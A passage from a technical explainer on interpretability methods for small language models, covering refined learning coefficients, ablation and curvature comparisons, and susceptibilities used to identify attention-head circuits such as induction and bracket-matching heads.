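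The case for a circuit therefore depends on the tests that followed. The first was to ablate heads at two points in training. At step 8,500, ablating 0:7 mostly hurt the completion of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By step 50,000, those words were no longer among the tokens it affected most, and ablating it hurt the same bracket patterns that depend on 1:5. Phrases such as "years ago" depended on the first-layer head 0:0 at step 8,500 and showed no sign of depending on the second-layer head 1:0, but by the end of training 1:0 handled them.

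The second test was path patching, which isolates the influence of one group of heads on another. Wang and colleagues ran the model with the layer 0 multigram heads' outputs replaced by their averages and saved the output of 1:5. They then ran the intact model, but replaced 1:5's output with the saved one. If the loss rises, 1:5 must depend on the outputs of those heads. They used artificial sentences, some with plain parentheses and some with a quotation inside the parentheses, where the model has to close the quotation first.

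For the nested sentences, the substitution raised the loss from about the time when the layer 0 heads seemed to change roles. For the plain sentences, it did some harm during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. This contrast is the best evidence for the circuit because it links the cooperation to the task that should need it. Wang and colleagues write only that nested brackets "may require" the layer 0 heads. As far as they know, nobody had previously found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language.

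The third piece of evidence is a composition score, which measures how much of what an earlier head writes into the running record is available to a later head for determining where it attends. The score is the size of the product of the two heads' matrices, divided by the product of the matrices' individual sizes. The scores between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and then rose together in LM4, while the scores between multigram and induction heads began to fall.

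The timing of these scores is more impressive than their size, which stays below 0.1 for the layer 0 multigram heads. Two heads with unrelated weights in a 256-dimensional record would score about 1/16, or 0.06, by chance. The previous-token heads reach about 0.15, so the links in the induction circuit are much more clearly above chance.

Jesse Hoogland, one of the study's three lead authors, described the search to Filan (2024) in *38.2*, an episode of an AI safety research podcast. He said the refined LLC hinted that information might be moving between layers, and the researchers checked this with ablations and composition scores. He considered the multigram circuit as fundamental as the induction circuit, but said the researchers still did not fully understand the model. Refined coefficients thus helped the researchers decide where to look, but the evidence that a circuit exists comes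 mainly from other methods.

### Comparison with curvature and ablation

Wang and colleagues also took six better-known measurements of the same model. Three use the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. The other three are kinds of ablation.

| Measure | What it computes | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | Sum of the curvatures in all directions | Whole model and single heads | Detects some stages and partly separates head types, with noise |
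| Fisher trace | The same sum, for text that the model itself generates | Whole model | Similar to the Hessian trace, but noisier |
| Hessian rank | Number of directions with curvature above a threshold | Whole model | Inconclusive |
| Zero ablation | Rise in loss when a head outputs zero | Single heads | Separates several head types |
| Mean ablation | Rise in loss when a head gives its average output | Single heads | Much like zero ablation |
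| Resampling ablation | Rise in loss when a head gives its output for a different text | Single heads | Separates head types best among the ablations |

The Hessian trace did best among the curvature measures. It marked the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but did not mark the one between LM2 and LM3. After LM4 it kept rising, while the LLC mostly levelled off. In layer 0, the trace distinguished the current-token head only by its magnitude. In layer 1, the trace for 1:7 had a distinct late peak, but the trace for 1:6 resembled that of a multigram head. On code, the trace was too noisy to interpret.

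The Hessian trace takes about as much computation as the LLC but much less tuning, because its results hardly depended on the settings. It uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimator uses first derivatives at many nearby points. The two methods are therefore unlikely to share the same errors, so their agreement is evidence that both are accurate.

Wang and colleagues did not fully test the other two curvature measures. The Fisher trace is based on the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how fast the model's predictions change as its weights move in each direction. They computed it only for the whole model, using 30 samples of text and 5 random directions, compared with 100 samples and 50 directions for the Hessian trace. Part of the Fisher trace's extra noise may come from these smaller numbers.

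Half the Hessian rank is a lower bound on the exact LLC, so in principle it is the most closely related of the three measures. But estimating it requires a threshold below which a curvature counts as zero, and no natural threshold exists. In one version, Wang and colleagues set it at 500. A direction contributes half its full amount to the LLC estimate at a curvature of about 6.7, so this version left out directions with up to 75 times that curvature. In the other version, they set the threshold at 7% of the largest curvature and could not make sense of the resulting curve. Their summary that the LLC consistently outperforms the curvature measures is stronger than these trials support.

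Ablation was a stronger alternative to the refined LLC. All three kinds of ablation distinguished the previous-token heads, the current-token head and head 1:7. They also showed more clearly than the refined LLC that 0:0 was a distinct kind of head for much of training. The refined LLC separated 1:6 and the current-token head more clearly, and it showed better that 0:0 would become a multigram head.

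At the end of training, ranking the heads by resampling ablation gave an order very close to their ranking by refined LLC. Ranking them by Hessian trace also gave a similar order, as expected, because a head's LLC estimate is roughly proportional to its Hessian trace when its curvature lies mostly in shallow directions. Someone who only wants to rank the heads in a finished model could use resampling ablation, which takes less computation and doesn't require sampling weights. It is uncertain how far this agreement extends to other models. In a model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues later found a rank correlation of 0.64 between LLC estimates and zero ablation on artificial bracket sequences, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

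### Three more training runs

Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture three more times from different random starting weights. Every run produced a current-token head, and in every run the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2. But two of the four runs, counting the original, developed only one induction head and one previous-token head. In some runs the whole-model LLC never fell, so those runs had no stage LM3.

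They then used the clusters from the original run to classify the heads in the new runs. Most heads were assigned to the right cluster. The mistakes they mention are in layer 0, where a previous-token head was misclassified as a current-token head in one run and the current-token head was not singled out in another. This is stronger evidence than the original clustering because nobody could adjust the clusters to fit the new curves. The comparison covers only the curves, so the support for the multigram circuit still comes from a single run.

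The runs with one induction head are also the closest the study comes to testing whether the curves can show that a structure is absent. A second induction head could have formed in those runs, as it did in others, but didn't. If the sorting of heads in layer 1 was as accurate as it appears, no other head in those runs had a curve that could be mistaken for an induction head's. However, inferring absence this way requires complete curves and a reference run in which the researchers already know what each head does.

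### Which results were predictions

With sixteen heads, several datasets and many checkpoints, some striking patterns will turn up by chance, so it matters which results the researchers expected. Wang and colleagues say they predicted four of their results: the lower values of multigram heads on code, the higher values of induction heads on code, the specialisation of head 1:6, and when the layers began to cooperate. They published the predictions together with the results, so their own account is the only evidence that the predictions came first.

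The researchers interpreted other results only after seeing them. They write that it was not obvious in advance how the coefficient would relate to head types or to the number of memorised multigrams. They chose the number of clusters by looking at the plots, and they were surprised by the fall in layer 0 coefficients that led them to the multigram circuit. These interpretations may still be right, but the link between high coefficients and memorisation has been tested less than the specialisation of head 1:6.

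The predictions are also limited to structures that the researchers already knew about or had reason to suspect. For example, they had already identified the induction heads using earlier scores. The study therefore shows that refined coefficients can distinguish known structures, and that they once helped to find a new one. It doesn't measure how often they would miss a structure that nobody was looking for.

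### Auditing a model without its checkpoints

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they could not "confidently" have clustered the heads without seeing the curves over training. They dropped the word "confidently" from this claim in the 2025 conference version. They add that the link between induction and code was clear only from changes in the curves, and that even the ablations and composition scores for the multigram circuit had to compare different points in training.

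An outside auditor often receives only the final weights. The Pythia models, which Ji and colleagues used, are an exception because they are public language models with 154 saved checkpoints. A single set of weights gives the auditor one refined coefficient per head and dataset. The evidence from this study supports two uses for these coefficients. One is to rank the heads, which resampling ablation does about as well.

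Auditors can also use refined coefficients to compare heads across datasets. The gap between heads 1:6 and 1:7 on code was still there at the end of training, so an auditor without earlier checkpoints could have found it, but only by thinking to test the heads on code. Their coefficients on the Pile made them look like duplicates. The problem is harder when a mechanism matters only on unusual inputs, because the auditor may not know what those inputs are.

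Developers could avoid part of the problem by saving checkpoints during training and sharing them with auditors. The auditor would still need a similar model whose heads have already been identified to interpret the curves, as the extra training runs illustrate. That is easy to arrange for two-layer transformers, but for a large commercial model it would mean studying a second large model in detail.

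Hoogland told Filan that researchers can study the geometry around a single snapshot without following the whole course of training. They can keep the weights fixed, change the data and see how the geometry responds. His group was only starting on this in late 2024. A few months later, Timaeus announced susceptibilities as a follow-up to the study of refined coefficients, meant to measure responses to much finer changes in the data. Researchers have since used susceptibilities to recover the same types of head in the small transformer.

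## Susceptibilities: how a component responds to a shift in the data

A data-refined LLC measures a component on a whole dataset, such as GitHub code, that may be very different from the training data. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a much smaller change. They define a susceptibility as the rate at which a given head's loss measure would begin to change if the training data shifted slightly, for example to include more code. The shift can be towards a dataset or a single token in a single context, so the method can relate each head to individual pieces of text.

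### Differentiating an average

Start with the training distribution q and a second distribution q′, the probe distribution. For a number h between 0 and 1, mix them:

q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′

At h = 0.01, 1% of the text comes from the probe. Let L(w) be the loss of the weights w on the training distribution and L′(w) their loss on the probe. The loss on the mixture is then

L_h(w) = L(w) + h · D(w), where D(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

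Next, choose a component. Its excess loss, φ, is the amount by which the training loss rises when only that component's weights change. Write ⟨φ⟩ for the average of φ over the local posterior. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as h moves away from zero, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

The definition of φ uses the training loss throughout. Only the posterior changes with h.

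Nobody has to retrain the model or even sample from the new posterior to find this derivative. The local posterior gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to exp(−nβ · loss), times the penalty for distance. Adding h · D(w) to the loss multiplies this probability by exp(−nβ · h · D(w)), which is about 1 − nβ · h · D(w) when h is small. Settings that do badly on the probe become less likely, and settings that do well become more likely. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 again, the average becomes

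⟨φ⟩_h ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβ · h · ( ⟨φ·D⟩ − ⟨φ⟩ · ⟨D⟩ )

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and D, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Dividing the change by nβ · h gives

χ = −Cov[φ, D]

A researcher can therefore predict the response to new data from random variation around the trained weights on the old data.

The name and the method come from physics, where a magnetic susceptibility is the response of a material's magnetization to an external field. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026), an introduction to the theory, illustrates the method with a simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins that point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbors. A wall with one gap separates the left half from the right. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance of one left-hand spin with the total of the left half was up to about 25 times its covariance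 with the total of the right half, so an observer could have detected the wall without looking at the grid. At high temperatures both covariances were small, and near the critical temperature, where distant spins become correlated, the ratio fell towards 1. In a network, nβ acts as an inverse temperature, so a structure that is clear at one setting might be hard to see at another.

### An example with four draws

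Suppose a sampler has drawn four settings of a head's weights, with these invented losses:

| Draw | Excess loss φ | Loss difference D | φ minus its average | D minus its average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.51 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.0012 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 |

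The covariance is 0.0005, so the susceptibility is −0.0005. The draws that raise the loss most on the training data raise it even more on the probe data, so adding probe data makes them less likely.

With nβ at 30 and h at 0.1, the formula predicts that the average excess loss will change by 30 × 0.1 × (−0.0005) = −0.0015, from 0.0300 to 0.0285. Multiplying each draw's probability by exp(−nβ · h · D) and computing the new average directly also gives 0.0285.

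### From datasets to single tokens

The loss on a dataset is an average over its tokens, and the covariance splits up in the same way. Write ℓ for the loss on one token y after a context x. The per-token susceptibility is

χ(x, y) = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

The susceptibility to any probe is the average of the per-token values over the probe's text. The per-token values therefore determine the first-order response to every shift in the data, as Wang and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning*. The values average to zero over the training distribution, because shifting the training data towards its own distribution changes nothing.

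A head's dataset-level susceptibility can be near zero even when the head responds strongly to individual tokens, because positive and negative values cancel in the average. On about 163,000 tokens of GitHub code, Baker and colleagues found that the positive values for head 0:0 of the small transformer summed to 171,561 and the negative values to −145,342, so most of the response canceled.

A negative per-token value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more, as we would expect if the head helps predict the token. Baker and colleagues say that such a head "expresses" the token. A positive value means that the token's loss tends to rise less than the overall loss, or to fall. They associate positive values with suppression, where the head makes the token less likely or makes a different continuation more likely.

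This reading needs a qualification, which follows from subtracting L in the formula. Take the four draws above, where φ has a variance of 0.00035, and suppose that the loss on a token changes in proportion to φ:

| When the head's weights change, the token's loss | Covariance of φ with ℓ | Per-token susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by as much as the average loss rises | −0.00035 | +0.00070 |
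| Stays the same | 0 | +0.00035 |
| Rises by as much as the average loss | 0.00035 | 0 |
| Rises three times as much as the average loss | 0.00105 | −0.00070 |

A value of zero means that the head matters as much for this token as for the average token, so a token that the head does not affect gets a positive value. Before analyzing their data, Baker and colleagues also subtract each head's mean over the sampled tokens, which again sets zero at an average. A strongly negative value is therefore fairly good evidence that a head promotes a token, but a mildly positive one could mean either that the head suppresses the token or that it does not affect it.

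### The link to refined coefficients

If only the head's weights can vary, the average excess loss times nβ is the estimate of the head's weight-refined LLC. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC.

The link is only approximate. A refined LLC on the mixed data uses the new loss both to draw the weights and to measure their excess loss, whereas the susceptibility uses it only to draw the weights. This difference can reverse the sign. In the example, the head's estimate on the training data is 30 × 0.03 = 0.90. At h = 0.1, the change in the posterior lowers it to about 0.855. If D is 0.50 at the trained weights, moving the head's weights raises D by 0.03 on average, and measuring excess loss on the mixture adds 30 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.09. The refined LLC therefore rises to about 0.945, even though the susceptibility is negative.

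The size of a susceptibility also depends on how much the probe differs from the training data. Suppose one probe is pure GitHub code and another is 90% training data and 10% GitHub code. Both shift the data in the same direction, but every head's susceptibility to the diluted probe is exactly a tenth of its susceptibility to the pure one. A large value may simply mean that the probe is very unlike the training data, so Baker and colleagues advise against reading much into differences in size between probes.

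The dataset measurements used 10% mixtures because the trained weights are more likely to be near a minimum for such a mixture than for the pure probe. The mixtures also provided a check on the estimates, since the average of the per-token values should be ten times the dataset-level value. Across all heads and datasets, the two had a correlation of 0.958 and a fitted slope of 9.79. The two calculations are thus consistent, but they use the same kind of sampling and could share its errors.

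### An estimator with two sets of draws

In practice, Baker and colleagues estimate a head's susceptibility as follows.

1. Draw weights with SGLD while only the head's weights may move. For each draw, record φ and D.
2. Draw weights again with every weight in the model free to move, and record D.
3. Combine the averages, where "head" and "full" indicate which draws to use:

χ̂ = −avg_head[φ·D] + avg_head[φ] · avg_full[D]

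For per-token values, ℓ − L replaces D. The main settings match those used for the 2024 refined LLCs, except that the spring is stronger (300) and the per-token measurements use only 100 draws per chain.

Estimating a covariance takes more draws than estimating an average. With 400 independent draws, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation beyond ±0.1 about one time in twenty. Successive SGLD draws are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, and small responses are hard to tell from noise.

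An ordinary covariance would use the head's draws in all three averages. The susceptibility instead takes the baseline for D from the full model, because its formal definition treats the head's excess loss as a quantity on the whole model's posterior that counts only where all other weights have their trained values. A shift in the data changes the probabilities of all settings of the weights, including those in which other components have moved.

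The consequences become clearer after some algebra on the estimator. Let D* be the loss difference at the trained weights. Subtracting D* from D everywhere does not change the result, so

χ̂ = −avg_head[φ · (D − D*)] + avg_head[φ] · avg_full[D − D*]

The factor avg_full[D − D*] is the same for every head. It measures how much the loss on the probe data rises or falls, relative to the loss on the training data, when the whole model's weights move at random. The estimator multiplies this factor by each head's average excess loss, so it adds the same pattern across the data to every head's susceptibility, scaled in proportion to that head's refined LLC estimate.

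In the example, D* is 0.50. Suppose D averages 0.60 over the full-model draws. The shared term is then 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.0030 and the head's own term is −0.0014, so the estimate is +0.0016, whereas the ordinary covariance was −0.0005. With these invented numbers, the sign changes because of the effect of moving other components. The table of per-token values above also assumes a single set of draws. In real estimates, the shared term shifts the table's zero point by an amount that varies by token.

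The algebra doesn't determine how large this term is in a real network. It could well be large, because in the small transformer the full-model draws move about a hundred times as many weights as the head's draws. If so, the raw susceptibilities of all heads would look similar, partly because of the estimator's baseline.

Later researchers keep the two averages but process the results differently. In the introduction to *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) use the same estimator and explain why the definition requires both sets of draws. They prove that a version with exact draws converges to the intended quantity as the amount of data grows. Their proof requires nβ to grow without limit and does not account for the errors of SGLD.

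The intended quantity is itself a rescaled version of the derivative. The exact derivative contains an extra factor for each component, which reflects the probability that all the other weights keep their trained values. Researchers do not estimate this factor, and usually remove it by dividing each head's values by their standard deviation across tokens. The result still shows which tokens a head responds to more than others, but not how strongly it responds overall, because weakly and strongly responding heads end up with the same spread.

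Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, add a step that removes much of the shared term. After rescaling each head's values, they subtract each token's average across all heads. This removes the shared term completely only if it makes up the same proportion of every head's rescaled values, which is roughly true when it dominates all of them. The subtraction also removes any genuine response that all heads share.

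### Influence functions

The shared term disappears if the quantity of interest depends on all the weights, because both averages then use the full-model draws. For example, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses only losses on datasets as the quantity of interest in its experiments.

The simplest such quantity is the loss on one test example. Its susceptibility to one training example is, apart from the centering, −Cov[ℓ_test, ℓ_train]. This estimates how the test example's loss would change if the training example were given more weight. Statisticians call such a measure an influence function, and Kreer and colleagues developed this Bayesian version for neural networks in 2025. Baker and colleagues treat influence functions as a special case of susceptibilities. The susceptibility of a head's excess loss relates a piece of data to part of the model rather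 than to another piece of data.

Classical influence functions multiply the slopes of the two losses by the inverse of the Hessian. This inverse does not exist when some directions have zero curvature, as they do in neural networks. The covariance is still well defined in that case. Elliott and Murfet show that when every direction is curved, the covariance agrees with the classical formula to leading order, up to a constant factor.

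The two kinds of susceptibility differ in their leading term. An influence function's leading term depends on slopes, so it vanishes for the excess loss because the excess loss has no slope at a minimum.

In an example with a single weight x, the overall loss is ½x² and one token's loss is 5 + x. Four draws of x at −2, −1, 1 and 2 give excess losses of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 2, and token losses of 3, 4, 6 and 7. The token's loss depends strongly on x, but its covariance with the excess loss is zero. This is because moving x away from 0 lowers the token's loss in one direction and raises it in the other, while the overall loss rises equally in both. The per-token susceptibility is therefore the same as for a token whose loss does not depend on x.

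The cancellation fails if the overall loss rises faster on one side than on the other, or if the token's own loss is curved. Elliott and Murfet's formula for the leading response has a term for each effect. They regard the curvature term as uninformative about structure and take the patterns in real susceptibilities as direct evidence that the loss surface is lopsided. But the curvature term also differs from token to token, so it could partly explain the patterns. Either way, a component can affect a token through the slope of that token's loss and still have only a small susceptibility.

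### Modes

Researchers collect the susceptibilities in a response matrix, with one row for each dataset or token and one column for each component. In 2025, Chen and Murfet set out the theory of modes, an attempt to explain why this matrix should contain patterns that reflect both the data and the model. Gordon and colleagues use the theory to interpret their results.

The modes of the data come from a table with a row for every possible context, a column for every possible next token, and the true probability of that token in each cell. A singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of simpler patterns in order of strength. Each of these patterns is a mode, and it combines one score per context with one score per token.

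Gordon and colleagues give the example of a full stop, which is followed by either a capitalized word or a new line. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for a capital and 0.2 for a new line after context A, these are reversed after context B, and both contexts are equally common. The strongest mode assigns 0.5 to each continuation in both contexts. The other mode, a contrast, adds 0.3 to the capital and subtracts 0.3 from the new line after A, and does the reverse after B. Adding the two modes gives the original probabilities.

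A per-token susceptibility is a weighted sum of responses to modes, minus a constant for each component:

χ(x, y) = Σ s(x, y) · χ_mode − constant

The weight s measures how strongly a mode is involved in token y following context x, and it depends only on the data. The response χ_mode is another covariance with the excess loss, and it depends on both the data and the component. Strictly, the sum runs over every combination of one mode's context scores with another mode's token scores. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so each head should respond similarly to both.

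For a whole response matrix X, the same sum becomes a product of two matrices:

X = A · P

Each row of A gives how much a shift in the data involves each mode, and each column of P gives how one component responds to each mode. Baker and colleagues derive the equation for shifts that change which tokens follow a context but not how common the contexts are. A shift from the Pile towards GitHub changes both, so the equation is an idealization for their dataset probes.

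Nobody can compute the modes of real text, because that would require knowing the true probability of every token in every context. Researchers instead apply singular value decomposition, or the closely related principal component analysis, to the estimated matrix X. Each resulting pattern pairs a group of tokens with a group of heads. But many different pairs of matrices A and P have the same product, so the patterns need not match individual modes. Baker and colleagues expect to recover combinations of modes, or a coarse version of them.

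If a component's response to a mode is zero, the mode drops out of the sum. Suppose no component responds to any combination that involves the contrast between capitals and new lines. A capital and a new line after context A would then have the same susceptibility in every component, even though the two differ greatly in the data. Gordon and colleagues say that the model does not "understand" such a mode. They expect responses to be near zero early in training and to grow as the model develops structure for the mode. The theory thus gives a reason to expect no response where structure is missing, but it does not prove that a missing response implies missing structure.

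### What the measurement costs

Every component needs its own set of SGLD draws, which makes the method expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate the computing time for one checkpoint as

m · C · (T + k · F)

where m is the number of components, C is the number of draws (around 100), T is the time for one training step, k is the number of probe datasets and F is the time to run the model forwards on one batch. If a forward run takes a third as long as a training step, measuring 16 heads on 10 probes with 100 draws takes as long as about 7,000 training steps, or a seventh of the small transformer's training run.

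For that model, the dataset measurements at 29 checkpoints ran on ten A100 graphics processors for about 20 hours. The per-token measurements, at one checkpoint per training run, took 16 of these processors 50 hours each.

Baker and colleagues also measured all 384 attention heads in each of two Pythia models. Measuring a single checkpoint cost around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, or about $5 and $13 per head. Preliminary work suggested that a subset of the heads might be enough. The researchers saw no practical obstacle to measuring models with 10 billion parameters, but they were less sure that simple analysis of the response matrix would still find interesting structure in large models.

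Quantities that depend on the whole model take much less computation, because one set of draws serves for all of them. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies this version to a model with 9 billion parameters, using the model's losses on parts of a benchmark as the quantities. The resulting matrix relates those losses to individual training examples but does not identify which heads are responsible.

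## What susceptibilities found in language models

Researchers at Timaeus have computed per-token susceptibilities for the small transformer and for language models up to about 400 times its size. In the small transformer, they could check the results against heads whose functions they already knew. They had no such heads to check against in the larger models, so they asked whether the groups of tokens made sense to a reader and whether another method found the same groups.

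### Three axes in the small transformer

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which include code, patents, emails and court opinions. They computed one susceptibility per head for each token and treated the two layers separately, so each token became a point with eight coordinates in each layer. Principal component analysis finds the axis along which these points spread out most, then the axis at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. On each axis, every token has a score and every head has a loading. Multiplying a token's score by a head's loading gives the axis's contribution to that head's susceptibility for that token.

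To interpret the axes, they took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many matched each of six simple patterns, such as the start of a word or a closing bracket. A token matches the induction pattern, one of the six, if it completes a pair that has already occurred in the text and normally follows the pair's first token no more than 5% of the time.

| Axis | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Tokens with extreme scores | Heads |
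|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns | The induction circuit against the rest |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets at one end | Five heads, including the three bracket-matching heads, against the rest |

On the first axis, most heads have positive susceptibilities for word endings and negative ones for word starts. Baker and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has learned to divide a stream of tokens into words.

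The interpretation of positive values as suppression doesn't fit these results well. The tokens with the most positive values include the end of "wavelength" and the "://" after "http". A trained model should predict these easily, so it would be strange if every head suppressed them. On patent texts, even the induction head 1:6 had more positive values for induction patterns than for tokens in general, although predicting such patterns is its best-established function.

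The shared term in the estimator offers a simpler explanation. It is positive for any token whose loss rises more than average when all the model's weights move at random. A confidently predicted token has a loss close to zero, so random weight changes can hardly lower it but may raise it a lot. The term would then be positive for easy completions in every head. If this is right, the first axis mainly ranks predictions by how easily random weight changes damage them and contains little information about any particular head. Recomputing the susceptibilities with each head's own draws in all the averages would show how much of the axis remains.

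The second axis is the main result. The heads with positive loadings on it are the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in layer 0, and the two induction heads in layer 1. Baker and colleagues count all five as the induction circuit. Induction patterns have negative scores on this axis, so it lowers these heads' susceptibilities for induction patterns and raises those of the other heads. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit promotes induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. Because the first axis has already captured what the heads have in common, it is safer to conclude only that the circuit's heads respond more like heads that promote induction patterns than the other heads do.

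This match is unlikely to be due to chance. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, and the signs of the loadings matched the right group in both layers. This happened in all four training runs, even though different heads make up the circuit in each. In one run, the only induction head is 1:0. The calculation did not use the heads' known functions, so a researcher without labels would have found the same groups.

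The circuit's signal is weak, however. In the layer that contains the induction heads, the second axis accounts for 0.39% of the variance, or about 45% of what is left after removing the first axis. Baker and colleagues obtained stable loadings across ten fresh samples of tokens, so the axis does not depend on the particular tokens sampled. But induction is a major mechanism in this model, and a mechanism for a rarer pattern could have an even weaker signal.

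Baker and colleagues write that the match for brackets is less clear than for induction. Closing brackets have strongly negative scores on the third axis in both layers, and the positively loaded heads include 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, the three that earlier ablations had linked to bracket-matching. They also include 1:4, whose role is unclear. It seems to specialise in verb-particle phrases and perhaps in web addresses, which one could call brackets only in a loose sense.

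As a further check, they repeated the analysis with susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 points in training. The second axis again separated the six multigram heads of layer 1 from the two induction heads. This supports the grouping, though both analyses use the same sampling method.

### Single tokens and whole datasets

The same token can have very different susceptibilities depending on how it is used. In scientific papers, head 0:0 has positive values for "to" as an ordinary word and negative values for "to" in the code for a mathematical arrow. In posts from a technology forum, head 1:7 has positive values for slashes in web addresses and negative values for slashes that mean "or".

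A very common token can dominate the result for a whole dataset. Head 0:1 has an unusually negative susceptibility to GitHub code. Baker and colleagues traced about a third of the gap between its negative total and head 0:0's to the space token, which makes up roughly a quarter of the code sample. Someone who saw only the dataset-level value might have suspected that the head had a mechanism for programming.

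Susceptibilities for Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, are small for all heads. For head 0:0, the susceptibility is −0.0013, compared with 0.016 for GitHub code. The positive and negative token responses almost cancel, adding up to 128,026 and −130,095 respectively. Common Crawl makes up about 18% of the Pile and resembles the rest of it, so a shift towards it changes little. A near-zero response to a dataset can therefore mean that the dataset is ordinary, even if the head is very active on it.

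### No correlation with ablation

If a negative susceptibility means a head helps predict a token, ablating the head should raise the loss on that token. Baker and colleagues tested this for heads 0:0 and 1:2, on code and on mathematics problems, by comparing each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss when they set the head's output to zero. The correlation was negligible in all four cases.

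They take this as evidence that susceptibilities carry information that ablation does not. In one legal text, repeated phrases stood out in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in its ablation effects. A less favourable reading is that the two methods measure different things and that a susceptibility is a poor guide to whether a head helps with a token. Ablation removes everything a head contributes, whereas a susceptibility measures how two losses vary together under small changes to the weights.

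The first axis is so large that the test is hard to interpret. Suppose ablation effects are uncorrelated with the first axis but perfectly correlated with the rest of a head's susceptibilities. In layer 1, the rest is 0.86% of the variance, so the overall correlation for a typical head would be √0.0086, or 0.09. In layer 0 it would be about 0.22. The test could therefore have almost missed a real link between a head's own response and its ablation effect. Removing the first axis before comparing would make the test more informative.

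Baker and colleagues also compared each head's average susceptibility for a token with how strongly the head's output matrix directly raises or lowers that token's score as the next token. The relationship was very weak in all sixteen heads, and its direction varied. This test ignores context and any influence that passes through later layers, so it could easily miss the effect of a previous-token head. Still, neither this comparison nor the first supports a literal reading of "expression" and "suppression" for individual tokens. The evidence is better for groups of heads, where the second axis agrees with labels that came from other methods.

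### Following the responses through training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same transformer through training. They combined the two layers, so each of 260,000 tokens had a vector of 16 susceptibilities, and mapped these vectors with UMAP, an algorithm that places points in two or three dimensions. UMAP keeps close neighbours close but can distort larger distances and densities, so they varied the number of neighbours it considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every map.

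The final map is long and thin, with bands of word endings, numbers, induction patterns and other types of token. Its length follows the first axis, which explains 95.19% of the variance in the combined data, and its thickness follows the second, which explains 2.62%. Combining the layers makes the induction circuit harder to recognise, because the second axis now has mostly positive loadings in layer 0 and negative ones in layer 1, and the circuit's heads differ from their neighbours only in degree. Without labels, a researcher might have thought this axis showed just a difference between layers.

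Early checkpoints provide a natural control. The model had not yet formed the induction circuit, so the theory of modes predicts responses near zero. Wang and colleagues averaged the susceptibilities over all induction patterns. The averages were small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began to rise rapidly some time before step 10,000. Induction heads mostly form between steps 8,500 and 17,000, so the responses were small well before the circuit worked.

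This control is less specific than it sounds, because responses to other patterns were also small at the very start, as expected of a model that had learned almost nothing. The most useful period is short, from step 1,000 to step 2,000 of 50,000, when responses to spaces had begun to change but responses to induction patterns had not. The small values are also averages over many tokens, so positive and negative responses could have cancelled out.

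The later rise in the averages is not specific to the circuit either. They became more positive in both layers, whereas heads that promote a pattern should have negative values. The shared term could produce this rise as the whole model got better at predicting repeated text. The second axis gives a more specific signal. Its share of the variance among induction patterns grew from 2.3% at step 9,000, when the induction heads were starting to form, to 6.4% at step 17,500. Over the same period, the bands for induction patterns and word endings separated on the map.

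The maps also revealed a new structure, which Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. It began as a group of spacing tokens that had separated from the main body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it as a protrusion. The fin contains spaces and line breaks that follow other spacing tokens. Tokens further out along it tend to have more spaces before them, sometimes hundreds. The researchers suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, perhaps spread across many heads, but they can't explain how it works. A head that averages over recent tokens might also respond more strongly to longer runs of spaces without counting them. In later work, Wang and Murfet stunted the fin by changing the training data.

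The fin does not appear in a plot of the first three axes. Wang and colleagues think the information that separates it lies in the fourth axis and beyond, each of which explains at most 0.33% of the variance. So an analysis that kept only the largest axes would have missed a structure that affects one of the most common types of token. The fin's prominence may depend on the small vocabulary, which often represents a run of spaces as separate tokens.

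Maps from all four training runs have a similar layout and a spacing fin, although different heads are responsible in each run. The main difference is that, as the fin develops, the spacing tokens detach from the main body in two runs but not in the other two. This consistency suggests that the maps aren't just noise, but it also raises doubts about how well they can tell models apart, a tension Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the runs developed two induction heads and two developed one, yet the maps look much alike. An auditor checking a particular model for an unusual mechanism needs a measurement that changes when the mechanism is present.

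### Clusters in a model with 14 million parameters

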